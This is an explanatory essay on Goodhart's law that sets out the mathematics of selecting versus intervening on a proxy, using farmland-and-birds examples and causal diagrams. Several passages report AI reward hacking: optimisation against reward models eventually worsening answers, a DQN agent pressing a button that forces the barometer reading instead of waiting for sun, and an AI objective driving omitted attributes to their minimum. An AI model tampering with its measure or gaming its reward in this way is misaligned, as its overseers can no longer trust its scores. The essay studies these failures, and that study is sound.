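Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that every heavy-tailed distribution can be reweighted to make its average as large as you like while keeping the KL divergence from the original as close to zero as you like. This matters to AI developers because they commonly use a KL penalty to keep a language model near its original behaviour while training it to score well. The proof shows that such reweightings exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing.

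Chi-squared divergence reflects the change, rising in the example from about 100,000 for the first reweighting to about 100 million for the second. KL is the average of ln w over the selected options, while chi-squared is the average of w itself, minus 1. An option that has become a million times as likely therefore counts as about 14 in the KL average and as a million in the chi-squared average.

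Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this property to guarantee that optimising an imperfect score does some good. They assume that the score, or proxy, has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that some base behaviour produces. With both measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chi-squared bound limits how far the remainder can move, so the rest of the rise in the proxy must come from the true reward:

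rise in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (rise in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

If we select the best of 100 on a normally distributed proxy, the proxy rises by 2.51 and √χ² is 7.0, so the formula guarantees an improvement only if the correlation exceeds 0.93. A weaker correlation may still give good results, but without that guarantee.

In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalising divergence from the base behaviour prevented some severe failures. One program controlled a few self-driving cars in simulated traffic and was scored on average speed. With no penalty, it blocked the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could go faster, and commuting time, which it was meant to reduce, rose about 25-fold. With a suitable chi-squared penalty, commuting time fell to about half the base level, and a KL penalty did nearly as well. The best chi-squared version beat the best KL version in four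 of the five tasks, but mostly by small margins, so the choice between the two measures mattered less in practice than in theory.

### Pools with a shared budget

Two quantities can be independent in general but dependent within an option pool. Let U and Y be independent, with each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Removing every option in which U + Y exceeds 1 leaves a pool that could describe plots of land where crops cover a share U and marsh covers a share Y.

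Y averages 1/3 over the options that remain. At a given value of U, Y can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 − U and averages (1 − U)/2, which is 0.45 at U = 0.1 and 0.05 at U = 0.9. Choosing the option with the highest U out of 100 gives an average U of 0.91 and an average Y of 0.044. As the number of options searched grows, the average Y of the chosen option approaches zero, the worst value Y can have.

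No buyer drained any marsh here: the budget had already excluded every plot with a lot of both. (An action that takes resources away from Y can produce a similar pattern by a different route.)

A looser budget makes the dependence harder to notice. If the limit on U + Y is 1.5 instead of 1, Y averages exactly 0.5 at every value of U up to 0.5. Someone who studied only the options in that range would conclude that U and Y are independent. Above U = 0.5, the average of Y falls steadily, to 0.3 at U = 0.9 and 0.25 at U = 1.

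### Relations that fail at the extremes

Garrabrant's example of extremal Goodhart has the same structure, except that the measure and the goal start out positively correlated, following a joint bell curve. A boundary then removes every option too far from the centre. The remaining options form a disc, in which the measure can reach its maximum only where the goal is zero.

Suppose the measure and the goal both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the boundary is a circle of radius 5. The boundary removes only about one option in 5,000, so it hardly affects the correlation. When the measure is 2, the goal averages 1.6. This average peaks at about 2.7 when the measure is near 3.7, then falls to 0.9 at 4.9 and to zero at 5. A sample of a few thousand options would show almost no sign of the decline.

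Random search would seldom get that far, though, because finding an option with a measure above 4.9 in this pool would take more than ten trillion draws on average. The danger is greater if the pool contains more extreme options or if the optimiser has a quicker way of finding them.

Real relationships depart from a straight line for similar reasons. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A pituitary disorder caused his height, whereas most tall players are tall for other reasons.

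### A measure made of value plus error

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is V + X, where V is the value and X is an independent error. Under very strong selection on the measure, the increase in V depends on the tail of X.

Suppose V is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we keep only the options where V plus an error X exceeds a threshold. An option needs an error above the threshold if V = 0, but only above the threshold minus 1 if V = 1. The average V among the options kept therefore depends on how much more likely an error is to exceed the lower level than the higher one. The table gives that average for three kinds of error: a bell curve with standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³.

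| Threshold | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

With bell-curve errors, the advantage of having V = 1 grows as the threshold rises, until almost every survivor has V = 1. With exponential errors, the advantage is the same at every threshold, so the survivors' average V stops rising. With power-law errors, an error above 100 is only about 3% more likely than an error above 101, so passing a threshold of 101 gives almost no information about V, even though only about one option in a million passes it.

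Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of the first and last columns. If the error's tail is heavy enough and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average value returns to its pool mean as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the average value rises without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find the same rise and fall for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with power-law errors. When goal and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the measure remains an excellent guide at the extremes.

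El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate where the decline begins when the goal is evenly spread and the errors follow a power law. If the correlation between goal and measure is 0.9, they advise against selecting less than the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve, far stronger selection still improves the goal.

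They call the decline a "strong" Goodhart's law and describe further optimisation as harmful to the goal. It is harmful compared with milder selection, but as long as error and value are independent, no threshold can push the average value below the pool mean. An option with a higher V can pass with a smaller error, so its chance of passing is at least as high as that of an option with a lower V. The covariance between selection weight and V therefore can't be negative. The same is true of taking the best of n, or of any other rule that never gives a lower weight to a higher measure.

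Kwa and Thomas named the return to the pool mean "catastrophic Goodhart". Some readers objected that ending up where you would have been without optimising wastes effort but is hardly a catastrophe. The name alludes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network completely loses one skill while learning another. How bad the outcome is also depends on the pool. A land buyer who ends up with an ordinary plot has lost little, but if the options are random rearrangements of the world, the average option is terrible.

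### When error and value are related

A more serious objection is that errors are seldom independent of value. An expert who rates research proposals may usually recognise good ones, with some random error. But a proposal designed to manipulate the expert can get a high rating because of what makes it bad. As a search reaches more unusual proposals, it may find more that are manipulative.

Kwa and colleagues accept that independence "seems to be violated in practice". They examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. If the errors were independent of the answers' quality, strong optimisation should then keep improving the answers, but earlier experiments with similar models had found that it eventually made them worse. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the answers' quality.

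Dependence can lower the average value of the selected options even without heavy tails. Suppose again that V is 0 or 1, with bell-curve errors that average zero in both cases, but the standard deviation is 2 when V = 0 and 1 when V = 1. The average value among the survivors is 0.62 at a threshold of 1, above the pool mean of 0.5, but it falls to 0.5 at a threshold of 2, 0.25 at 3 and 0.005 at 5. This happens because the worse options have more variable errors, so nearly all of the extreme scores come from them.

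*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a counterexample in which making a measure more accurate makes selection less effective. The value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the error is an independent bell curve with standard deviation 2, the average value of the selected options rises without limit as the threshold rises. Suppose the error is then removed from every option whose value lies more than 1 from the average. High scores now come almost entirely from middling options with large errors, because these are far more common than options whose value is high enough to pass the threshold without any error. The paper gives the limit of the average value as 0, but it is 1, because the middling options with values near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. The paper's conclusion still holds, since the average no longer rises without limit even though the measure has become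 more accurate for the options with the highest values.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. Checking averages and variances would therefore not reveal the dependence. But the tail of the error is heavier where the goal is lower. As the threshold rises, the selected cases come from ever lower levels of the goal, and their average goal value falls without limit.

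When the goal and the error follow a joint bell curve, the outcome is easier to predict. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for each unit by which a high threshold rises, the expected goal changes by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. This is the slope of the straight line that predicts the goal from the measure. With a = 4, b = 1 and no covariance, it is 0.8. If c = −1, so that better options tend to have more negative errors, it rises to 1, because an option that scores highly despite such an error must be very good. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and selection makes the goal steadily worse. That can't happen if the goal varies more than the error, as Majka and El-Mhamdi assume.

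In the heavy-tailed model, where huge errors tend to occur at small values of the goal, selection leads to worse results when the tail is lighter. Under independence, the opposite happens. A larger shape parameter makes the tail lighter. Doubling a high threshold divides the expected goal by four when the shape parameter is 3, and by sixteen when it is 5, because with a lighter tail an error of a given size occurs only at even smaller values of the goal.

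## What changes when the optimiser intervenes

The selection theorem, and every bound built on it, assumes that the optimiser does not change its options. The second buyer of farmland changes his. He takes an average plot, with 20 pairs of nesting birds, and works on it until it yields 7.5 tonnes per hectare. Records of yields and bird numbers, even for every plot in the district, are not enough to predict how many pairs he will end up with. The prediction also requires knowing what affects what.

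### Causal diagrams

The geneticist Sewall Wright began to draw this kind of knowledge as diagrams in the 1920s, with arrows running from causes to effects. He needed the arrows because an equation works in both directions. Judea Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates the problem with a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, linked by

y = βx + e,

where e stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra lets us rearrange this as x = (y − e)/β, as if the symptom produced the disease. An arrow from disease to symptom, with no arrow back, rules that out.

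An arrow in a causal diagram means that one variable may directly affect another. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption because it rules out any direct effect, so a diagram's main assumptions are its missing arrows.

In a dry district, moist soil is good for both crops and birds. The causal diagram has three variables, with one arrow from soil moisture to yield and another from soil moisture to birds. No arrow joins yield and birds, because neither affects the other. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly at it, so moisture is the only parent of both yield and birds. A causal path follows the arrows forwards, so none runs between yield and birds in either direction.

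If a diagram has no loops, and the unexplained influences on its variables are independent of one another, then the probability of any combination of values is a product. It has one factor for each variable, the probability of that variable given its parents:

Pr(moisture, yield, birds) = Pr(moisture) × Pr(yield given moisture) × Pr(birds given moisture).

### Finding a high yield and forcing one

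Suppose half the plots are moist and half are dry. High yields occur on 30% of the moist plots and 10% of the dry ones. Moist plots average 22 pairs of birds and dry plots 18, whatever their yields, so the overall average is 20.

A buyer who picks at random among the high-yielding plots is conditioning on yield. Out of 1,000 plots, 150 moist ones and 50 dry ones qualify, so three quarters of her candidates are moist and she can expect 0.75 × 22 + 0.25 × 18 = 21 pairs. Selecting for yield changes the mix of moist and dry plots among her candidates but doesn't change the plots themselves. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes observation as passively filtering samples and intervention as modifying a mechanism, which produces a new probability distribution.

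Pearl writes do(X = x) for an action that sets X to x. To predict its effect, we delete the equation that used to determine X, put the value x in its place and keep all the other equations. As Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, notes, Strotz and Wold first proposed "wiping out" equations in this way in 1960. In terms of probabilities, the factor for X disappears from the product. If V₁, …, Vₖ are the other variables, then

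Pr(v₁, …, vₖ given do(X = x)) = Pr(v₁ given its parents) × … × Pr(vₖ given its parents),

with X equal to x wherever it appears as a parent. This is the truncated factorisation. Applied to the farm, it gives

Pr(moisture, birds given do(yield = high)) = Pr(moisture) × Pr(birds given moisture).

Conditioning on a high yield gives almost the same expression:

Pr(moisture, birds given yield = high) = Pr(moisture given yield = high) × Pr(birds given moisture).

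Selection and intervention differ only in the factor for moisture. High-yielding plots are mostly moist, but forcing a dry plot to yield more does not make it moist. When high yields are forced, half the plots are therefore still dry, and the average across all of them is 20 pairs instead of 21.

Finding and forcing sometimes give the same result. Nothing in the diagram affects moisture, so a farmer who irrigates a dry plot can expect 22 pairs of birds, the same as a buyer who chooses a plot that is already moist. Finding and forcing give different results for yield because yield has a parent that also affects the birds.

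A farmer cannot set a yield directly. He spreads fertiliser, and the harvest still depends partly on the soil. The formula extends to this case. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) models an intervention by replacing one variable's factor with a new factor that describes the variable under the intervention, and it allows the new value to be random. If fertiliser adds 2.5 tonnes to the yield on any soil and affects nothing else, the factor for yield changes, while the factors for moisture and birds stay the same.

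### The condition that protects Y

The general condition follows from the same formula. We can draw the action as a separate variable, A, with an arrow to everything it directly affects. We then divide the other variables into two groups. The first is upstream of Y and contains Y itself and everything with a causal path to it. The second contains the rest.

To get the probability of Y alone, we sum the truncated product over all the other variables. We begin with those that are not upstream of Y, taking effects before their causes. Each of their factors is a set of probabilities that adds up to 1, so it drops out. What remains is the product of the factors for Y and the variables upstream of it. If no causal path leads from A to Y, then A is not a parent of any of these, and the product is the same as before the action:

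Pr(Y = y given do(A = a)) = Pr(Y = y).

Pearl's 1995 paper states that an intervention on a variable "can affect only the descendants" of that variable, meaning the variables that its causal paths reach.

This guarantee is stronger than the selection theorem's in two ways. Selection on U keeps only the pool mean of an independent Y, so the plot the buyer chooses may have 13 pairs or 26. An action with no causal path to the birds leaves each plot with the birds it would have had anyway, so if the second buyer's plot had 26 pairs, it still has 26. The size of the action also makes no difference, whether it adds one tonne per hectare or ten, provided the larger dose doesn't open a causal path to the birds.

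The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Draining a field might drive away three pairs of birds while the new ditch attracts three others. The average then stays at 20 only because the two effects happen to cancel, and a deeper drain could change it.

The farmer's actions can affect the birds through any causal path, including one that runs through yield itself. If denser wheat hides nests from foxes, then anything that makes the wheat denser affects the birds, even if the farmer changes nothing else.

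Pearl's 1995 paper opens with a farming problem from the statistician William Cochran. Farmers fumigate the soil to kill eelworms and so grow more oats. They choose which plots to treat, and both their choices and the number of birds and other predators depend on last year's eelworm population. In farm records, treated and untreated plots may therefore have different numbers of birds, even though Pearl's diagram has no causal path from the fumigant to this season's birds.

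That protection may last only a season. If next year's birds depend on this year's eelworms in the same way, the fumigant will affect the birds a year later by killing eelworms. A diagram that shows no path to Y has to cover the whole period over which Y matters.

### Three explanations for one correlation

Suppose that in the dry district, where yields and bird numbers follow bell curves, the correlation between them is +0.3. This could arise because both depend on moisture, because higher yields feed more birds, or because the birds' droppings enrich the soil and raise yields. All three explanations can fit the same records exactly.

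A buyer who takes the best of 100 plots can expect 20 + 0.3 × 4 × 2.51 ≈ 23 pairs, whichever explanation is right. The second buyer, who adds 2.5 tonnes to an average plot with fertiliser that affects only the crop, can expect 23 pairs if grain feeds the birds, but only 20 under either of the other explanations.

Better statistics on yields and birds would not help the second buyer, because more data can make a correlation precise without showing what causes what. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) presents the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, a general result that observational data virtually always leave the effects of interventions underdetermined. In Pearl's view, every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test. The buyer could, however, run an experiment by fertilising some randomly chosen plots and counting the birds.

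A correlation can also come from how a pool was put together, as it did in the pools with a shared budget. Suppose an agent lists only plots that have a high yield, many birds or both. Any low-yielding plot on the list must then have many birds, so a buyer who chooses a listed plot for its high yield can expect fewer birds than the list's average, even if yield and bird numbers are independent across the district. Fertilising a listed plot would still not change the number of birds on it.

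### Why the selection bounds no longer help

The bounds on selection hold because picking the best of 100 options can make any option at most 100 times more likely. In the original district, a plot with no birds lies five standard deviations below the average, so if bird numbers follow a bell curve, about one plot in 3.5 million is that bad. Selecting the best of 100 plots on yield can raise the chance of getting such a plot to at most one in 35,000, however yields and birds are related. An insecticide that leaves nothing for birds to eat can make it almost certain that the first plot treated has no birds.

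An action can also produce something the pool never contained, such as a plot with a chemical in its soil that no plot in the district has ever had. Such a plot had probability zero in the old pool, and multiplying zero by any finite selection weight still gives zero. The chi-squared and KL divergences from the old pool become infinite, so a limit on the shift in Y that scales with either divergence no longer restricts the shift.

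The bounds are of little use under intervention, even if every state the action can produce already existed somewhere. They still hold as inequalities for any new distribution over the old states. But while the number of options inspected limits the divergence under selection, whatever happens to Y, the divergence under intervention depends on what the action does to the birds, which is what the second buyer wanted to find out.

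The selection theorem fails for a related reason. It assumes that the average number of birds at each yield stays the same and that only the proportions of high- and low-yielding plots change. But a sprayed plot and an unsprayed plot that both yield 7.5 tonnes may have different numbers of birds. In Manheim and Garrabrant's words, a regulator who intervenes "changes the state-space".

### Four cases

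The effect of selection depends on whether Y is mean-independent of U in the pool, while the effect of intervention depends on whether the action has a causal path to Y. Together, these two questions give the four cases in the table. In each case, the first buyer takes the highest-yielding of 100 plots, and the second raises an average plot to the same yield, 7.5 tonnes. The bird numbers are expected pairs, and the average before either buyer acts is 20 in every case.

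| | The action has no causal path to birds | The action has a causal path to birds |
|---|---|---|
| **Birds are mean-independent of yield** | Fertiliser that affects only the crop. Selection: 20. Intervention: 20. | Insecticide. Selection: 20. Intervention: 12. |
| **Birds are not mean-independent of yield** | Fertiliser, where moist soil helps both crops and birds. Selection: 23. Intervention: 20. | Ploughing up hedges, where hedges shelter birds and take land from crops. Selection: 17. Intervention: 10. |

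The top-left cell is the only one in which both buyers leave the birds as they were. Yields there vary with soil minerals, and bird numbers vary with nearby trees. The minerals and the trees are unrelated, and the fertiliser doesn't affect anything a bird needs.

In the insecticide cell, the records look just the same. Birds eat insects, and insects eat crops, but nobody has sprayed before, and insect numbers hardly differ from plot to plot. A cause that doesn't vary can't produce a correlation. The first buyer can therefore rely on the selection theorem and expect 20 pairs. The second buyer sprays, and if the surviving insects can feed only 12 pairs, he has lost eight. The independence in the records was real, and it was no evidence that spraying would be harmless. (Insecticide is only one of several ways in which an action can reach a variable that was previously unrelated to yield.)

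In the shared-cause cell, selection changes Y but intervention does not, contrary to the usual expectation that selection is less disruptive. The first buyer's search for yield leads her to moist soil, where she gets three more pairs of birds than average. The second buyer's fertiliser doesn't affect moisture, so he keeps the 20 he started with. The extra birds are welcome, but moist soil may also attract mosquitoes, in which case selecting for yield would bring more of them too. Someone who wanted to keep Y unchanged should prefer the fertiliser.

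In the last cell both methods lower the number of birds, but by different amounts. High-yielding plots tend to have less hedge, with a correlation of −0.3 between yield and birds, and the first buyer loses three pairs. The second buyer loses ten of his 20 pairs because he ploughs up the whole hedge where they nested, and he makes up the rest of the yield with fertiliser. The correlation need not match the effect of the action in size, or even in direction. Suppose that in the dry district one standard deviation of extra moisture adds half a tonne of grain and 2.4 pairs of birds. Irrigating a plot to gain that half tonne brings 2.4 pairs, but buying a plot with half a tonne more grain brings only 0.6 on average, because much of the variation in yield has causes other than moisture.

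So neither condition implies the other. The optimiser's action can have a causal path to a variable that is statistically independent of the target, and no causal path to one that is correlated with the target.

Many optimisers use both methods, picking an option first and then working on it. The two effects then add up:

new average of Y = pool mean + Cov(w, Y) + average effect of the action on the selected options.

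The last term is the property change in Price's equation. If the first buyer takes the best of 100 plots in the dry district and then sprays it, selection brings her from 20 pairs to 23. If the insecticide removes two fifths of the birds on any plot, she loses about nine of those pairs and ends up with 14. Selection makes the loss slightly larger than on an average plot, because there were more birds to lose.

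### Causal Goodhart

In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on a measure because it has tracked their goal, and the action breaks the correlation. Suppose a conservation agency in the dry district wants more birds but finds them hard to count, so it uses yield as a measure of where they are. Yield has a correlation of 0.3 with bird numbers, so the agency pays farmers to fertilise. Yields rise, but the number of birds stays the same.

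Garrabrant's original account gives a test for telling causal Goodhart from the other types. Causal Goodhart disappears if you sample a world in which the measure is high instead of causing the measure to be high. An agency that took yield as a perfect guide to birds might expect a plot 2.5 standard deviations above average in yield to be equally far above average in birds, with 30 pairs. Buying the highest-yielding of 100 plots would bring 23 pairs, and fertilising an average plot to the same yield would leave it with 20. Of the ten pairs missing after fertilising, seven are also missing when the agency merely samples, so they are due to regressional Goodhart. The other three are missing only when it intervenes, so they are due to causal Goodhart.

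The test also works for a variable that nobody was trying to measure or improve. The insecticide causes the loss of eight pairs, but picking a plot that already yields 7.5 tonnes would not. However, the test requires a pool that contains high values, and an intervention may push the measure to a level that no existing option reaches.

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) compares sampling and causing almost directly, in a simulation of a dog that wants to walk in the sun without a coat. High air pressure makes sunshine likely in the next period, and a barometer in the house usually shows whether the pressure is high. The dog can wait and take a small penalty, go out with or without a coat, or press a button that sets the barometer to "high" without affecting the weather.

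Ashton trained two standard learning programs, A2C and DQN, ten times each on this problem, with the true pressure hidden from them. A2C learned every time to wait until the barometer rose by itself, which earned an average reward of 4.15. DQN learned every time to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, which earned 2.05. When Ashton made the pressure tend to persist from one period to the next, DQN still pressed the button in every run, and the gap widened to 3.58 against 0.87.

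Ashton suspects that the difference lies in how the programs learn. DQN stores past experiences and learns from them in batches, without a record of whether the dog had just pressed the button, so it mixes sunny walks after genuine high readings with wet walks after forced ones. A2C learns only from experience gathered under its current strategy. This is one small artificial problem, and Ashton notes that including past actions in the programs' input might solve it. But DQN made the mistake with a barometer that has only two readings, so causal Goodhart can occur without an extreme value of the measure.

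### Three ways to break a measure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms of causal Goodhart by the place in the diagram where the regulator, their name for the optimiser, intervenes.

The optimiser may act on a shared cause of the measure and the goal. In their example, students take two tests with correlated scores, and a teacher trains general test-taking skills. Suppose each score is the student's skill plus an independent error, and that skill and each error have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the tests is then 0.5. If training halves the standard deviation of skill, the correlation falls to 0.2. If training brings everyone to the same skill level, the correlation is zero, because students' scores then differ only through error, and a high mark on one test no longer predicts a high mark on the other.

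Both scores may still have improved. If the agency irrigates all the dry plots in the simplified district, the average rises from 20 pairs to 22. Picking high-yielding plots used to bring an extra pair, but now it brings none because every plot is moist. The measure has stopped working even though there are more birds than before. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore say only that further selection or intervention on the measure can be counterproductive, and that the overall outcome need not be worse.

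The second possibility is that the goal affects the measure through an intermediate step. If a guard checks that a diamond is safe by watching a camera feed, the diamond's presence affects the image, and the image affects the guard's report. Somebody who controls the image can keep the guard reporting that the diamond is safe whether or not it is there.

Lastly, the regulator may set the measure directly, as a teacher does by altering grades. Ashton's dog does the same by pressing the button. If the teacher alters only some grades, the grades as a whole become less informative but not useless.

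When the regulator sets the measure, or a step that lies only between goal and measure, the action has no causal path to the goal. The goal therefore keeps its old value, for the same reason that fertiliser does not affect the birds. Without a causal path, an action cannot harm Y, which is useful to someone who wants Y left alone, but it cannot raise Y either.

Some errors look like causal Goodhart but arise without any intervention. Suppose the agency wrongly believes that grain feeds the birds, when in fact moisture causes both. The false belief does little harm as long as the agency only buys high-yielding plots. But if it restricts its search to a single valley where all the soil is equally moist, yield no longer predicts bird numbers, and the agency can expect the plots it chooses to have no more birds than the valley's average. Manheim and Garrabrant class such failures as regressional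 or extremal, because the agency has only selected plots.

### Where the path starts

Kai Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) includes the optimiser in the diagram. Arrows lead from the optimiser's settings and from random features of the environment, through any loop-free arrangement of other variables, to a measure and a goal. Fronsdal defines potential tampering as a path from the optimiser's settings to a variable that moves the measure and the goal in opposite directions, or moves only one of them. He calls a path from the environment to such a variable a generalisation problem, as when a robot trained in simulation meets different conditions in the real world.

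In one of his examples, an optimiser shares out a fixed budget and tries to maximise the average amount per person. With 1,000 units and 100 people, the average is 10. The measure does not require the number of people to stay the same, so if the optimiser can change it, the best score comes from having only one person, who receives all 1,000 units. The true goal includes a large penalty for changing the number of people. As long as that number is fixed, the measure and the goal always agree, so no amount of past data would reveal the missing penalty.

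Fronsdal's shared cause is narrower than Manheim and Garrabrant's because it has to push the measure and the goal in opposite directions. Irrigation that helps both crops and birds would not qualify. But his definition is very broad in another way, because it includes actions that raise the measure and leave the goal unchanged. That suits an agency that hoped fertiliser would bring more birds. A buyer who only wants to avoid harming birds would accept an action that doesn't affect them, and would object only if it raised the measure while harming them.

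In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz lists three things that an optimiser can get wrong about a causal diagram: its arrows, the formulas attached to them, or the distribution of the random influences. Each error can arise because the optimiser learned something false, because the world changed afterwards, or because the optimiser's own action made a diagram inaccurate that would otherwise have stayed accurate. Mateusz calls this last kind a non-interference failure, in which the action also has effects through "invisible side channels" missing from the diagram.

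The insecticide buyer fits this description. His picture of the district, in which crop yields depended on minerals and birds depended on trees, was accurate as long as nobody sprayed. Mateusz points out that, strictly speaking, an intervention on a diagram's variables can't change its causal structure. If it appears to, the diagram was incomplete. A fuller diagram would have included the insects, with arrows to both crops and birds, even though the insects had never made a visible difference to either.

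Mateusz traces all Goodhart problems to misunderstood causal relationships, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant hold that causal Goodhart requires no misunderstanding. Much of the disagreement comes from their definitions. Manheim and Garrabrant include any case where optimisation destroys the statistical relation between measure and goal, even if a teacher does this knowingly and for good reasons. Mateusz counts a case as a Goodhart problem only if the optimiser, on learning the result, would see that it should have acted differently.

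The typology works less well for regressional Goodhart, which it explains by a direct link from the intervention to the measure. Mateusz argues that the noise can't be one of the diagram's random influences, because nothing affects those. But selection doesn't have to affect the noise. It favours options in which the noise was already high, as when a buyer picks the best of 100 plots using a faulty measurement, without changing the land.

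## How actions reach variables that used to be unrelated

The second buyer lost eight pairs of birds by spraying, in a district whose records showed no relation between yield and birds. An action can affect a previously unrelated variable in several ways. The method may have side effects or use up something the other variable needs. It may also overwhelm whatever had been cancelling out a real causal link, or lead other people to change what they do.

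### Side effects of the method

There is usually more than one way to raise U, and an optimiser that counts only U and its own costs has no reason to prefer a harmless one. Suppose the second buyer can gain his 2.5 tonnes per hectare with fertiliser, which costs £250 for the plot and affects only the crop, or with insecticide, which costs £240 and removes eight pairs of birds. He chooses the insecticide because it saves him £10. He would do the same to save a penny, or if the insecticide removed all 20 pairs, because he doesn't count the birds. A charge of more than £1.25 for each lost pair would change his decision.

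He may also mix the two. Suppose that each method gets more expensive the more he relies on it, so that gaining x tonnes costs cx²/2, with a different c for each method. The cheapest mix splits the gain in proportion to 1/c. If both methods have the same c, he gains 1.25 tonnes from each and loses four pairs, assuming that the loss is proportional to the gain from spraying. If c is four times as high for insecticide, he still gets half a tonne from it and loses 1.6 pairs. In general,

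change in Y = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + …,

where xᵢ is the gain in U from method i and sᵢ is that method's effect on Y per unit of gain. This route is closed if s is zero for every method he uses. The existence of a harmless method isn't enough.

Past records can mislead because they describe the methods people used at the time. If insecticide was too expensive for decades and its price then halves, farmers with the same objective will start using it and harm birds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophes, makes a similar point about AI systems. Incompleteness alone doesn't make an objective unsafe, because the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

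Side effects can also appear only at scale, as they do with Manheim and Garrabrant's windmills.

### Shared resources

Even a method with no side effects of its own must use resources such as land, money or time. If Y depends on the same resources, raising U can lower Y.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which this always happens. The state of the world is a list of attributes. Any increase in an attribute raises a person's welfare but also uses more resources, and a limit on resources restricts which states are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. An AI system gradually changes the state to increase an objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

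Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends up at its floor. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which the robot could use to improve an attribute that is in its objective. The objective could then still rise, so the state could not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this isn't surprising and need not be bad, since life at the floor may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the condition under which the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. For every level of welfare, the possible states with at least that much welfare must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a state pushed too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.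 This holds, for example, if the extra welfare per unit of resources falls towards zero as each attribute increases, and some technical conditions are met.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and the quality of engagement.

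Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total welfare of 16. The squares add up to 80, which leaves some slack, so the system can at first raise revenue and engagement without lowering the other two. After that, it raises them by lowering diversity and well-being. Welfare can reach 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the objective is still rising at that point, and it peaks when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Welfare is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

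The model's conclusion depends mainly on its assumption about resource use, which implies that cutting back any attribute always frees resources for the others. This rules out cases where one good thing supports another. Suppose a bean crop depends on wild bees that nest in hedges, and that a field with a share h of its area under hedge can yield at most 5 + 10h − 25h² tonnes. The yield is 5 tonnes with no hedge and peaks at 6 tonnes when hedges cover a fifth of the field. A farmer who cares only about beans will therefore keep a fifth of his land under hedge. If he starts with none, he plants some, and any birds that nest in hedges benefit. If he starts with half the field under hedge, he ploughs up more than half of the hedge.

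The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), also mentions reviewers' concerns about how far the results apply to current real-world systems and how hard the conditions are to interpret. It still describes the paper as formalising an important issue in a novel way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. In one, the robot keeps every attribute that its objective leaves out at its present value. If the objective matches the person's welfare while those attributes are fixed, any gain in the objective is an equal gain in welfare. They admit that this is hard to achieve when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

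Alternatively, the person can keep updating the objective to include the attributes that currently add the most welfare for the resources they take. On the website, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the person should switch the system off. The guarantee holds only if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. If the robot could waste resources, it could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest policy would be never to switch it on.

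### Paid and unpaid tasks

A worker's attention is a shared resource too. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

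In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and her personal cost depends on all her efforts together. She increases her effort on each task until a little more would cost her as much as it earns her. Raising the pay for one task therefore changes her effort on another only if work on the first makes the second harder or easier.

Suppose a teacher puts effort a into test drill and b into discussion, at a personal cost of

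(a² + b²)/2 + kab.

The school pays p per unit of a. It pays nothing for b, but she enjoys discussion, which gives her a reward of 1 per unit. She chooses a and b so that

p = a + kb and 1 = b + ka,

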